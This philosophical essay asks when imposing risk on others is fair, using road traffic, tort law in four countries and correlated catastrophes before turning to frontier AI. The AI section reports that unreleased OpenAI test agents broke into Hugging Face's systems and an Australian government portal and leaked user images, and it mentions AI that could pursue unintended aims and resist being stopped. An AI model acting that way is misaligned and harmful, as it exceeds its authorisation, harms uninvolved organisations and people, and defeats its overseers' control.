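The person who never drives is in a similar position to Jeb. In the example of seven drivers and three walkers, she bears a 21 in a million risk of death each year. Suppose the risk is instead of an injury that costs £500,000. The equivalent of Jeb's fifty cents is then £10.50 a year, so if a car breaks her back in the first year, she will have received £10.50 towards a loss of £500,000.

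According to Keating (2025), the court in *Losee v. Buchanan*, an 1873 New York case, thought that people exposed to an unusual risk were adequately compensated by their right to impose similar risks on others. That right might satisfy someone who plans to buy a car, but it is no use to a six-year-old or to someone whose disability prevents her from driving. In the English reservoir case that Fletcher discussed, the judges made the person who imposed the greater risk pay for the damage, and people who cannot drive can benefit from that rule.

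The table shows what each person would pay in an average year if everyone drove carefully and insurers charged only the expected cost of injuries.

| Rule | Each of seven drivers | Each of three walkers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone insures herself against her own injuries | £3.00 | £10.50 |
| Drivers pay for walkers' injuries and insure themselves against their own | £7.50 | £0 |
| Drivers pay for everyone's injuries | £7.50 | £0 |
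| Everyone pays equally into one fund | £5.25 | £5.25 |

Insurance spreads the financial loss under all four rules, so the rules differ only in who pays. When everyone insures herself, a walker pays three and a half times as much as a driver, even though the drivers create all the danger. Requiring drivers to pay for one another's injuries as well does not change what they pay on average, as Fletcher's argument about reciprocal risks implies.

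*Just Social Risk Imposition and the Demand for Fair Risk Sharing* (Cai, 2022) gives a reason for choosing between the remaining rules. Cai observes that many common risks result from a society's choices about its institutions, so the society has to justify those risks. When such a risk turns into harm, victims must receive compensation, and everyone who benefits from the risk should share the cost. The non-driver should therefore pay the same £5.25 as the drivers if she benefits as much as they do, as Quong's argument suggests. People who find that charge unfair have a reason to doubt that she benefits equally.

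She does benefit from traffic, and making vehicle owners pay for injuries can take account of this. A delivery company that pays for the injuries its vans cause will pass some of the cost on to its customers, so she will contribute when she orders groceries, but she won't contribute to the cost of injuries caused by strangers' leisure trips.

### Avoiding the risk and benefiting from it

So far the comparison has followed Fletcher in basing the walker's claim to compensation on unequal risk. Slavny (2014), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, argues that this is the wrong basis. He considers fairness, standing and causation as possible moral reasons for Fletcher's principle and finds none of them compelling. He thinks it matters more how far each party could have avoided the risk and who gained from the activity.

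An ordinary accident doesn't show whose view of liability is right, because different considerations all support the same claim. If a man driving to the cinema hits a woman on a crossing, three things support her claim: he imposed much more risk than she did, he could easily have gone another way or stayed at home, and he was the one who gained from the trip.

Fletcher's and Slavny's views give different answers in other cases. Suppose a volunteer who drives her neighbours to hospital hits one of her regular passengers while on her way to collect another. Her car endangered the passenger much more than he endangered her, so Fletcher would give him a claim against her. But he benefits from her driving and she gets nothing for it. Slavny's view suggests that making her pay the whole cost would be unfair, and that perhaps the hospital or all the passengers should share it.

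Another case strongly favours Slavny's view. A man runs across a motorway at night for a bet, although there is a footbridge nearby. He mostly endangers himself, so Fletcher cannot say that his carelessness makes the risks reciprocal again. But Slavny can say that the man could easily have avoided the danger and that the driver could not.

A pedestrian could avoid every car by never going out, though, so his test has to account for what each person would have to give up. A driver who slows down by ten miles an hour might lose a minute, while an old woman who stays indoors might lose most of her friends. By this test, the six-year-old has the strongest claim, because she could do little to avoid the danger and gained little from the driver's trip. Unequal risk may still be useful to a court as a rough sign of who should pay, because a judge can see which party posed the greater danger more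 easily than he can measure what each gained.

### Keating's argument for sharing losses

Keating agrees that benefits matter and thinks burdens should be in proportion to them, so the people who benefit from a risky activity should share the cost of the injuries it causes. This is hard to arrange when accidents are rare and isolated. It is easier for large organised activities. A company that makes enough glass bottles knows roughly how many will burst and how much to add to the price to pay the people they injure.

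A single driver is in the first position because he may never hurt anyone and could not pay if he did, while millions of insured drivers are in the second because their accidents, taken together, are about as predictable as the bursting bottles. Keating allows societies to draw the boundary in different places. Employers may pay for injuries their workers cause, motorists may pay through no-fault insurance, or everyone may pay, as in New Zealand's accident scheme.

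The philosopher Arthur Ripstein objects that this argument has no natural limit. If it is unfair to leave people with losses from bad luck, society should also compensate people struck by lightning. Keating replies that people have reason to resent what others do to them but not what the weather does. That is a good reason to treat road injuries differently, although someone struck by lightning may need help just as badly. In *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability*, Keating (1997) gives a similar answer to Fletcher's complaint that spreading losses belongs to distributive justice, not tort law. He says that those who pay do so because of what their enterprise has done, not because they are rich.

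Keating (2025) sees a practical obstacle on the roads. When a driver and a pedestrian collide, both driving and walking contributed to the accident, and without rules about crossings and right of way it may be impossible to say which was responsible. But legislators can decide in advance that the vehicle's side pays, and they have a good reason to, since the vehicle supplies nearly all the energy that injures people.

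### How four countries treat an injured pedestrian

EU law requires motor vehicles to be insured against injuries to other people, and section 143 of Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988 imposes a similar requirement. But a liability insurer pays only what the insured person owes, so a pedestrian's claim against a careful driver depends on the liability rules in her country.

In Britain, an injured person generally has to prove that the driver was careless. If both were careless, the court reduces her damages under the Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act 1945 according to her share of the responsibility. The French law of 5 July 1985, section 7 of the German Road Traffic Act and article 185 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act 1994 instead make the vehicle's involvement the starting point for liability. In Germany, the vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, pays. The Dutch Supreme Court added rules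 based on victims' ages in the early 1990s.

| Country | If the driver was careful | If an adult pedestrian was careless | If a child was careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | The insurer still pays | Full damages for injury, unless her fault was inexcusable and the only cause | Full damages under 16, unless the child sought the injury |
| Germany | The keeper still pays, up to a limit, except in cases of force majeure | The court may reduce her damages, sometimes to nothing | No reduction under 10, unless the child acted intentionally |
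| Netherlands | The owner pays an adult unless he can show that the driver was in no way to blame | At least half her damages, unless that defence succeeds or she was almost deliberately reckless | Full damages under 14, unless the child was almost deliberately reckless |
| Britain | Nothing from the driver or his insurer | Reduced damages if the driver was careless too | Reduced damages, judged by what one can expect of a child that age |

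A Scottish case shows how much these rules can matter. In 2004 a thirteen-year-old girl, Lesley Jackson, got off a school minibus on a country road, stepped out from behind it and was hit by a car going at about 50 miles per hour. The trial judge found that the driver had been careless, but put 90 per cent of the responsibility on her. An appeal court reduced her share to 70 per cent, and in 2015 the UK Supreme Court reduced it to 50 per cent, by three votes to two, so she received half her damages. Under the French or Dutch rules she would have received all of them. A German court could have reduced them, because she was over ten. If the driver had been going at a careful speed and still hit her, she would have had no claim against him in Britain.

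German and Dutch law also treat an injured driver differently from an injured pedestrian, much as Fletcher would. When two vehicles collide in Germany, their keepers normally divide the loss according to how far each vehicle caused it, but a keeper owes the other nothing if he and his driver took every care the situation required. He cannot use that defence against a pedestrian. The Dutch article does not cover people in another moving motor vehicle, so they must rely on ordinary fault law. French law is more generous to drivers, who, like pedestrians, can claim without proving fault. But an injured driver's own fault can reduce or eliminate his damages, whereas a pedestrian's fault usually makes no difference to her claim for injury.

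German keepers pay without anyone having to blame them, and their insurers spread the cost, so pedestrians can be compensated even if it is unfair to blame a driver who took every reasonable precaution, as a defender of the British rule can say. Knowing they will be paid seems unlikely to make pedestrians much less careful, because the fear of being hit by a car is already a strong reason to look before crossing. The British rule also leaves the pedestrian with the burden of proof when she may be unconscious, too young to give a clear account or unable to remember the accident.

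Strict liability makes drivers pay more for insurance. This could be a serious burden on someone who needs a car because of a disability. A government could subsidise his premium, which would be fairer than leaving the people he might injure without compensation.

### Injuries that money cannot repair

Mr Hurt's $5 million can pay for nursing, a suitable house and the wages he will lose, but he still can't walk. Compensation meets Nozick's standard when the damage is to a fence, but very rarely when the injury is a broken back. After a death, payment does not undo the harm, but Keating (2025) says it can replace the income that a family depended on, acknowledge who was responsible and prevent the person who caused the harm from profiting at the victim's expense. A small child has no income that her family depends on, so a system that pays only for financial losses would give her parents almost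 nothing if she were killed.

*Risk, Precaution, Responsibility, and Equal Concern* argues that compensation can correct an unfair distribution of risk only when the harm is reversible. When the harm is irreversible, society has a collective responsibility to regulate the risk fairly beforehand. A town with a good insurance scheme is therefore still responsible for building a safe crossing outside its school.

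On Endörfer's stricter ex post view, a practice is impermissible if it will predictably kill someone and nobody would suffer a comparable loss without it. Ambulances may break ordinary traffic rules if, for example, doing so kills one person in a collision but saves two patients who would otherwise have died. The same argument might justify delivering food and medicine, but not driving to the cinema, because across a whole country such trips are almost certain to kill someone, and nobody would die if people stayed at home instead.

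Most people would find a ban on leisure driving far too demanding, and drivers could object that they need some freedom to take small risks for ordinary purposes. Endörfer himself suggests that perhaps governments should not set speed limits at which some people are almost certain to die. If cars went slowly enough where people walk, they would seldom kill the people they hit, and more of those people would have injuries that compensation could help with.

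## Which features of traffic the argument depends on

Slower cars would make traffic fairer by reducing the danger, and a good insurance scheme would do so by compensating for losses afterwards. One can find out which features make traffic fair and which only help by starting with a practice that has them all and removing them one at a time.

Imagine a town of adults who all drive and walk about equally often. Its traffic has nine features:

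1. Each person imposes about as much risk as she bears.
2. Anyone exposed to the risk can take up driving.
3. Each exposed person gains more from the practice than the risk costs her.
4. A crash harms few people and does not set off others.
5. People know roughly how often crashes happen.
6. The same rules bind everyone, and the police enforce them.
7. People can do something to protect themselves.
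8. Injured people receive compensation.
9. The town can change the practice if the results are bad.

Few people would call this practice unfair. But removing one feature at a time can make a feature that matters seem unnecessary, because another feature may make up for its absence. Without compensation, for example, these residents could insure themselves at the same price, but a neighbour who never drove would have grounds for complaint.

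### Benefit, joining and equality

Suppose the residents give up their cars and play Russian roulette on one another instead. Once a year they pair off, and each draws one of 1,150 revolvers and fires it at the other. Only one of the revolvers is loaded, with a single bullet in one of its six chambers, so everyone imposes and bears a 1 in 6,900 chance of death. The risks are equal, but nobody gets anything in return for them, and the practice is plainly unjustifiable.

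This example is a slightly unfair test of equality, because the players aim at people and the danger is the point of the game. Steigleder excludes risks that are part of an action's purpose from those he generally permits. A fairer example replaces the revolvers with garden engines that do nothing useful and occasionally throw a piece of metal over the fence. It shows that benefit and equality answer different complaints, because a resident can still object that her neighbours endanger her for no benefit, but she can't say that they treat her worse than they treat themselves.

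If the law let only the rich drive, everyone else would still get cheap deliveries and fast ambulances, which would be worth more to them than the risk. Most people would still think the practice unfair. Excluding people is not always unfair, since only trained people may drive trains and passengers seldom resent it. But a train driver takes the passengers where they want to go, and they could apply for her job. A rich man driving to his club does nothing for the people he passes, and the law stops them from ever driving. Repealing the law would hardly help them if a car still cost more than they could ever save.

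To remove only the equality of risk, suppose everyone may drive and everyone gains, but the only road from the hill runs through the valley, so valley residents bear a yearly risk of 9 in a million and hill residents bear 3 in a million. The valley residents have a complaint, but its strength depends on the alternatives. If the only other route is a steep track that would raise everyone's risk to 10 in a million, equalizing the risk would leave the valley residents worse off too.

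Steigleder, who adapts an argument of John Rawls, would permit an unequal distribution in such a case, within limits. The practice must protect each exposed person's rights better than they would be without it. People who bear more risk, or at least their descendants, must generally have a chance to leave that position. Those who gain more must contribute more to insuring the victims. On this view, it matters whether a family from the valley could ever afford to live on the hill.

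In *Risk Equity*, Viscusi argues for equalising the cost of saving a life across policies, rather than equalising the risk people face. Suppose the council can spend the same money to save one life in the valley or four on a busy ring road, where each driver already faces less risk than a valley resident. Viscusi's rule favours the ring road because more lives would be saved there. He argues that the rule would also help minorities, whom politically driven policies now disadvantage. But the rule covers only how to spend a safety budget, so it leaves open whether the hill residents should pay more into that budget because they create the danger in the valley.

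### A fuel whose danger nobody can estimate

Suppose all drivers switch to a cheap new fuel with fumes that may be harmful. Chemists cannot say whether the yearly chance of a fatal illness from the fumes is 1 in a billion or 1 in 100. Everyone burns the same amount and breathes the same air, so drivers impose equal risks on each other, whatever the size of those risks. But no driver knows whether she gains overall. If she would accept a risk of up to 50 in a million for a year's driving, as in the earlier example, a risk of 1 in 100 is 200 times the most she would accept.

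The driver only needs good reason to believe that the risk is below 50 in a million, because she would make the same choice whether it was 5 or 20. Demanding an exact figure would be too strict. Hansson notes that people very rarely know a probability for certain, except in textbook cases with fair dice and coins.

The precautionary principle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, is meant for situations like this. International treaties and European law allow authorities to act, and often recommend that they do, when scientists reasonably suspect a danger but cannot yet establish it. The town could, for example, restrict the fuel to a few volunteers on a test track until chemists know more.

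Even a well-established rate may be the wrong one to use. Oberdiek thinks people should describe a risk in its gravest form, so that nobody averages a West Virginia coal miner's risk with the lower risk of other people in coal country. Simons asks in his Jotwell review whether this means using the still higher risk of inattentive miners, or of miners who choose not to use safety equipment. Oberdiek's rule has no clear stopping point, but his concern is reasonable, because a town-wide average for the fuel could hide a serious danger to the family next to the filling station.

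### Rules, self-protection and learning from accidents

Traffic rules matter mainly because they keep the risks low and similar. If the town abolished its rules and everyone went on driving as before, the practice would seem just as fair, though in reality some people would soon drive faster. But equal enforcement also matters, even when it doesn't change the risks. If the police enforced the speed limit against everyone except town councillors, who happened to drive carefully anyway, other residents would still have reason to resent the exemption, because the councillors could endanger them whenever they liked without being punished.

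It is harder to tell whether the argument depends on people being able to protect themselves. If a permanent fog kept pedestrians from seeing or hearing cars coming, but drivers slowed down enough that the number of deaths stayed the same, a careful walker would be in as much danger as a reckless one. She would have lost something, but so would everyone else, and few people would call driving unfair for that reason. Self-protection can also hide unfairness, as when parents keep their children off the streets.

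For the last feature, suppose the town signs a contract that forbids any change to its roads for a century, and crashes at one junction turn out to kill three people a year. In the first year, nobody has treated anyone unfairly. By the tenth year, the people who use the junction face a known danger that the contract forbids anyone to correct.

Even good advance testing leaves problems to correct later. Before airbags became common around 1990, engineers tested them with dummies representing many body types, including infants and pregnant women. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the airbags still injured a considerable number of people, most of them slightly, and engineers substantially reduced these injuries by studying real accidents.

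### Separate deaths and one shared death

The remaining feature is that crashes are small and separate. They would not be separate if every car in the town had the same new brake part, which would either work forever or fail in all the cars on the same afternoon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem with three safety valves in one factory hall, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. The chance that all three fail is 1 in a billion only if the failures are independent, and a single fire could destroy all three valves.

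In *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017) show how links between risks change the pattern of deaths even when nobody's own risk changes. In their example, one person has a 1 in 2 chance of dying and another a 1 in 4 chance.

| How the two risks are linked | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deaths never coincide | 2/8 | 6/8 | 0 |
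| The risks are independent | 3/8 | 4/8 | 1/8 |
| The deaths coincide as often as possible | 4/8 | 2/8 | 2/8 |

The expected number of deaths is 0.75 in every row. As the correlation rises, the best and worst results both become more likely.

With 1.19 million road deaths a year worldwide, slightly more than WHO's estimate for 2025, and a population of 8.2 billion, the average person's risk is about 1 in 6,900 a year. A practice with a 1 in 6,900 chance each year of killing everyone at once would give each person the same annual risk. Over 70 years, the chance that it kills everyone is 1 − (1 − 1/6,900)^70, or about 1 per cent. The table assumes that the population stays the same.

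| | Separate road deaths | One shared death |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly risk per person | 1 in 6,900 | 1 in 6,900 |
| Expected deaths in a year | 1.19 million | 1.19 million |
| Expected deaths over 70 years | About 83 million | About 83 million |
| Chance that nobody dies in a given year | Practically none | 6,899 in 6,900 |
| Chance of extinction within 70 years | Practically none | About 1 per cent |

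The shared practice spreads its risk more equally than traffic does, because road risk differs threefold between rich and poor countries. Its outcome is also more equal, since either everyone lives or everyone dies. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (Keeney and Winkler, 1985) distinguishes fairness in people's chances from fairness in who finally dies, and *Equity in Social Risk* (Keller and Sarin, 1988) found that both affect people's judgments. The shared practice does well on both, so anyone who thinks it is worse than traffic needs a reason other than unequal treatment.

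One reason is that nobody would survive to pay or receive compensation. After a fatal crash, an insurer can at least support the victim's children. The people running the shared practice could pay everyone in advance, but those payments would only be a share of the gains and would not make up for the loss.

People also could not learn from the disaster. Engineers can identify a dangerous junction after a few crashes, but the shared practice would have no accidents before the one that ended it. A clean record would be very weak evidence of safety, because even at a yearly risk of 1 in 100, the world would have a 90 per cent chance of getting through ten years unharmed. At a yearly risk of 1 in 6,900, the chance of having avoided disaster would take more than 20,000 years to fall to 5 per cent. Near misses and tests of parts of the system might provide some evidence, but nobody could check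 the estimated risk against a count of disasters.

Extinction would also prevent all later lives. If 8.2 billion people live for 70 years each, about 117 million are born every year, or 117 billion over another thousand years. A 1 in 6,900 chance of losing them is an expected loss of 17 million lives for each year of the practice, about fourteen times the number of road deaths. Philosophers dispute whether this counts as a loss, and some think people who never exist cannot be worse off for it. Such people certainly cannot take part in an exchange of risks.

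### The case for counting equal risks equally

Someone might answer that the two practices are equally bad, because each person has the same chance of dying in either, and her death is no worse for her if others die too. Bernard and colleagues themselves note that it is not obvious that society should be averse to catastrophes, meaning it should prefer deaths to be more spread out when the expected number is the same.

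Aversion to catastrophes can also lead to more deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of preferring a 1 in 1,000 chance of one death to a 1 in 100,000 chance of fifty deaths. Over 100,000 such choices, this preference would lead to about 100 deaths instead of 50, though many people might think it sensibly cautious. The argument is strong when the same kind of choice comes up repeatedly, but much weaker for extinction, which leaves no further choices over which the results could average out.

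Evidence is mixed on whether people are averse to risks that could kill several people. *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* describes a choice between the certain death of one unidentified person in a population of N and an independent 1/N risk of death for each person. The independent risks might kill nobody or several people, and the results suggest that most people are averse to the possibility of several deaths. A later literature review in *Catastrophe aversion* (2016), a report from the French industrial safety institute ICSI, found more evidence against such aversion than for it. Even a clear preference about a handful of deaths would be weak evidence of what people should think about extinction.

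The claim that the two risks are equal for each person is also doubtful. If a woman dies in a crash, her children will probably still grow up, her friends will remember her, and someone else may finish her work. If everyone dies, none of that will happen. She therefore has a reason of her own to fear dying along with everyone else more than dying in a crash, even if she gives no weight to people who are not yet born. Someone who cared about nobody else might not have this reason, but few people are like that.

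Correlation is also a problem for Endörfer's ex post view, which gives a victim's objection its full weight if there will almost certainly be a victim. Road traffic almost certainly has victims every year, while the shared practice will most likely harm nobody for centuries. If near certainty is what matters, the view makes the shared practice easier to justify than ordinary driving.

### Whether equality makes catastrophes worse

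Planners who try to spread a risk equally may make a large loss more likely. Suppose a town must choose between two policies for ten people, each with one expected death. It can let one named person die, or it can expose all ten to independent 1 in 10 risks of death. The second policy is more equal but has a 26 per cent chance of killing two or more. Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, proved that anyone who judges policies by the number of deaths and prefers equal risks must be willing to gamble on that number.

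But the town could choose the victim by lottery. Each person would have the same 1 in 10 chance of dying, and only one would die. Bernard and colleagues point out that Keeney's conflict depends on the individual risks being independent. In their example, two people each have a 3 in 8 chance of dying, but they never both die. This arrangement is more equal and less catastrophic than the independent risks in the table.

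A planner often doesn't know how the risks are linked. In *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity*, Blanchet, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine three buildings in an earthquake zone and enough money to protect two of them fully. If the planner protects two, exactly one building collapses. If she divides the money equally, each has a 1 in 3 chance of collapsing, but she may not know how many will collapse together. It could be exactly one in every earthquake, or all three in a third of earthquakes and none in the rest. Blanchet and colleagues prove that in Keeney's model, more equality always brings more of this uncertainty.

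Knowing the accident rate may not be enough to prepare for accidents. A resident who knows that her building has a 1 in 3 chance of collapsing can decide whether to live there. The town also needs to know whether the buildings are likely to collapse at the same time, because it may have enough hospital beds for one collapse but not for three.

### Sorting the features

The cases suggest that some features make a risk fair, some keep it fair as conditions change, and some partly make up for a missing feature.

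| Feature | Main role | Chief doubt about that role |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to each exposed person | Makes the risk fair | It depends on which alternative one compares |
| Rough equality of risk | Makes the risk fair | Steigleder allows some inequality, and Viscusi would equalise something else |
| Real possibility of joining | Makes the risk fair | People may not need it if those who take part serve them |
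| Known accident rates | Keeps it fair | Nobody can say exactly how much uncertainty is tolerable |
| Common, enforced rules | Keeps it fair | Equal enforcement also seems to matter for its own sake |
| Ability to change the practice | Keeps it fair | With an untested risk, people may need it from the start |
| Self-protection | Substitutes for safer conduct by others | It can move the burden onto the exposed |
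| Compensation | Substitutes for equality of risk | Some think it necessary even when risks are equal |
| Small and separate harms | Disputed | It is irrelevant if only each person's own risk counts |

Compensation can make up for unequal risk when money can repair the injury, but it can't replace benefit. Steigleder gives compensation a larger role because he thinks that if everyone gains from a dangerous practice but only some people are hurt, society must act as an insurer for all of them. Compensation would then be one of the features that make a risk fair, even in a town where everyone faces the same risk.

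Steigleder also denies that equality is the main justification for driving, because people who walk or cycle and never drive are not part of the exchange. He appeals instead to the driver's control, since a driver who takes the required care can be sufficiently certain that she will not hit a pedestrian who also obeys the rules. He adds that a ban would restrict her freedom too much.

This has the advantage of applying to non-drivers, but it applies less well to a child who runs into the road without knowing the rules. It also does not explain why a law that let only the rich drive would seem unfair even if they all drove carefully. Each careful driver can be confident about her own journey, but millions of such journeys will predictably kill people. Steigleder recognises this kind of problem with exhaust fumes, which do significant harm only when many cars produce them. Unlike that harm,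 each crash is caused by only one or two cars, but road planners still have to expect deaths that no single driver expects.

Steigleder holds that a risk is generally prohibited if a failure would harm a great many people, even if the risk appears controllable. He says that special precautions against such risks may have to be too strong rather than too weak, unless the precautions could themselves cause a catastrophe. He would therefore generally permit driving only on the condition that accidents harm people separately, rather than a great many at once.

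Compensation and the ability to correct mistakes both depend on this feature. Someone who counts only individual risk should accept this, even though she would leave the feature out of the table.

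## Which of these features frontier AI development has and lacks

Road crashes happen separately, but some researchers fear that an AI system could kill people all over the world at once. Someone might use it to make a biological weapon, or the system might pursue aims its developers never intended and be impossible to stop. AI also does smaller harm, for example when a chatbot gives bad medical advice or helps a criminal write fraudulent messages. These smaller harms are much more like road accidents, so each feature of traffic needs checking against both kinds of harm.

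Published comparisons with driving are rare. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a family in a taxi that reaches a canal bridge just as it begins to open. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible family would refuse. Häggström thinks the head of an AI company who is deciding whether to release a new model has even more reason for restraint, because nobody knows the probability of disaster, billions of lives may be at stake, and the company, unlike the driver, has not asked the people it endangers. However, a new model may also do far more good than saving five minutes.

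Decker uses driving to reach the opposite conclusion in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People who drive to work may run someone over, so he thinks they cannot object to AI merely because it might kill others. If they argue about how likely AI is to kill others, he says, they have already accepted consequentialism. But Hansson and Fletcher can permit driving and still object to an equally large risk imposed on different terms.

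Neither Häggström nor Decker asks which of the conditions that make traffic fair also hold for AI, so the answers in this table have no published source. Several are open to dispute.

| Feature | Smaller AI harms | Catastrophic AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Equal risk | Partly, where users endanger one another | No |
| Anyone exposed can join | Mostly, as a user | No, with a partial exception for open models |
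| Each exposed person gains | Probably, for most people | Unknown |
| Small and separate harms | Often, but one fault can affect many firms | No |
| Known rates | Some early records | No, only judgements |
| Common, enforced rules | In part | In part, mainly duties to test and disclose |
| Self-protection | Some | Hardly any |
| Compensation | Often possible | Not for the worst outcomes |
| Ability to change the practice | Usually | Only before the disaster |

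### Who imposes the risk and who bears it

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) observes that a handful of companies dominate frontier AI development, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. If their work could cause a global catastrophe, they expose everyone to that risk, while a nurse or a farmer imposes no comparable risk on them.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate how vulnerable various groups are to 24 kinds of AI risk, and how responsible each group is for addressing them. On a scale of 1 to 5, members of the public and others affected by AI had median scores of 4 or 5 for vulnerability to nearly every risk, but mostly 2 or 3 for responsibility. Developers of general-purpose models scored 4 or 5 for responsibility. They scored 3 or 4 for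 vulnerability, mainly because they face lawsuits, damaged reputations and regulation.

Saeri and colleagues point out that such a gap is normal in aviation and medicine, where engineers and manufacturers are responsible for the safety of people who cannot check their work. Mandatory standards, enforcement and liability help close the gap there, but for AI these are new or missing. The comparison with aviation also fits Fletcher's theory, because an AI company resembles the owner of a plane that flies over houses more than it resembles one motorist among others.

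In the summer of 2026, models under test harmed organisations that had no part in the tests. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes how 700 OpenAI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which provides infrastructure for AI developers. OpenAI later admitted that its agents had also entered a non-public Australian government portal for Medicare and leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible for the Hugging Face breach, according to Porcaro's *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026).

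Porcaro described the data losses known in July as fairly benign. But the models were unreleased, so customers were not yet getting anything from them in return for the risk. The ChatGPT users were at least OpenAI's customers, but the people who rely on the Australian portal may never have used an AI model.

### Developers would die too

A defender of the companies could reply that their staff would die in the same catastrophe as everyone else. This gives them a reason to be careful that a factory owner lacks if he lives far from his factory's smoke.

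However, sharing a risk is different from exchanging risks. The taxi driver would also die if he misjudged the jump, and the family may still refuse. Suppose a developer's work has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing both him and his neighbour. Both bear the same risk, but the developer creates all of it. Fletcher compares the risks that two people impose on each other, and here the neighbour imposes none.

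Sharing the danger may also not make the developer careful enough. If his work brings him wealth, fame or influence over the future, he might accept a 1 in 100 chance of death for it. His neighbour, who gets a slightly better chatbot, might accept only 1 in 10,000. The developer would then take a 1 in 1,000 risk, which is ten times what his neighbour would accept. Häggström notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the risk of catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent in 2023. Amodei must have known that he was in danger too, and his company continued to build more capable models.

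### Rival companies endanger one another

The companies do impose risks on each other. Suppose there are five, each with 10,000 staff, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing everyone on Earth. Any two of them impose equal risks on each other. But only 40,000 (about 0.0005 per cent) of the 8.2 billion people each company endangers work for its rivals. By comparison, in the example of seven drivers sharing the road with three walkers, 40 per cent of the risk that each driver imposed fell on other drivers.

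Fletcher thought that careless driving might be reciprocal among careless drivers. That would give them no defence against a careful driver or a pedestrian, who does not impose the same risk on them. For the same reason, an AI company has no such defence against the public.

A company might instead argue that stopping would achieve nothing because its rivals would carry on. Häggström lists this among the likely motives of AI companies, along with each company's belief that humanity will be better off if that company builds superintelligence first. The argument resembles that of someone who buys a heavy car because everyone else has one. Even if it is true of each company separately, it supports a limit that binds all of them. LawAI reports that in September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for a slower pace. If they would all prefer to go more slowly, they can hardly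 defend the present speed as an exchange that benefits each of them.

A company has a better defence if its taking part makes catastrophe less likely. If its rivals copy its safety methods, for example, the public may be safer than if it had stayed out. But the company has to show that this benefit outweighs the danger of adding another competitor, and the industry's history gives some reason to doubt that it does. Häggström recounts that the founders of OpenAI distrusted DeepMind, and that distrust of OpenAI then led to the founding of Anthropic and xAI. Each group wanted to make the technology safer, but the result was four competing companies.

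### Using a model and building one

Members of the public can perhaps take part in frontier AI development as chatbot users, but not as developers. Almost anyone may open an account, much as almost any adult may learn to drive, but someone who asks a chatbot to summarise a report endangers hardly anyone. Her account does not let her train a frontier model, and she could not afford to train one anyway, since Ramakrishnan puts the companies' combined spending at hundreds of billions of dollars.

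Perhaps, then, an AI company is more like a car manufacturer, and its users are like drivers. The comparison fits some kinds of misuse. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches coding so well that a novice learns enough to steal from someone's cryptocurrency wallet. He thinks it would be implausible to make the developer pay merely because it released the model. Similarly, American courts do not require car dealers to check whether their customers have valid licences.

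A dealer can leave this to others partly because the state licenses drivers and the police stop dangerous ones. No comparable system covers people who use AI models. The comparison also fails for dangers that arise before a sale, since a car in a showroom endangers nobody but OpenAI's agents attacked other organisations during testing.

Open models are a partial exception to the claim that only developers impose the serious risks. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with suitable computers can alter the model and try to remove its safeguards. If an open model could help design a deadly virus, many people could endanger everyone else.

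If frontier AI gave everyone the ability to make a virus, the exchange of risk would still not be fair. Most people have no wish to make one, so a few would impose the risk and billions would bear it. The benefit of being allowed to drive may be worth the danger from other drivers, but a person who would never make a virus gains nothing from being able to make one.

Open models also have benefits that a simple comparison of risks leaves out. Ramakrishnan points out that independent researchers can examine them for dangers, and that they may prevent a few companies from becoming too powerful. A model that finds weaknesses in software can help a hospital repair its systems, but it can also help a criminal attack them, and he considers it an open question which side will gain more. Companies can also give defenders a head start, as Anthropic did when it gave one recent model to operators of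 critical infrastructure before releasing it more widely. Early access helps a hospital protect itself, although its patients still have to rely on the hospital.

### What the exposed gain

AI already benefits many people, including some who never use it. Models write software, assist scientists and help doctors diagnose patients. Ramakrishnan stresses that developers receive only part of the value they create. For example, a patient who gets a better diagnosis because their doctor used a model pays the developer little or nothing for it. If AI helps cure common diseases, almost everyone could gain, much as people who never drive gain from ambulances.

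Frowe's objection to Quong applies here too. Diagnostic tools that hospitals already use cannot justify the risk of training a more powerful model, because the hospitals will have those tools either way. On her view, a company can count only the good that the new model might do. Ramakrishnan, writing about liability, also warns against judging AI development as a whole. He thinks advanced medical models are probably worth developing even if fully autonomous agents do more harm than good.

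The strongest argument from benefit is that people will also die if AI is delayed. Decker thinks that AI as capable as a human being offers the only plausible way to prevent death. Since everyone now alive will otherwise die, he regards extinction as a change in when people die. The same could be said of any fatal car crash, and no court would accept it as a defence. But his point about deaths during a delay still deserves an answer.

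Suppose AI would save a million lives a year once developed, and delaying it by a year would make its development safer. Counting only people alive today, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by more than 1 million in 8.2 billion, or about 0.012 percentage points. If AI would prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths a year, as Decker hopes it might, the reduction would have to be more than about 0.7 percentage points. The case for speed depends on how great the benefit would be and how much a delay would reduce the risk, and nobody knows either with confidence.

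People would also gain unequally from faster AI development. A sick man of eighty may have few years left to lose, and may die before a slower programme produces a cure. A healthy six-year-old could wait twenty years for the same cure, and would lose a whole life in a catastrophe. Hansson requires that each exposed person gain, and the child may not, even if the average person does.

### Consent and public opinion

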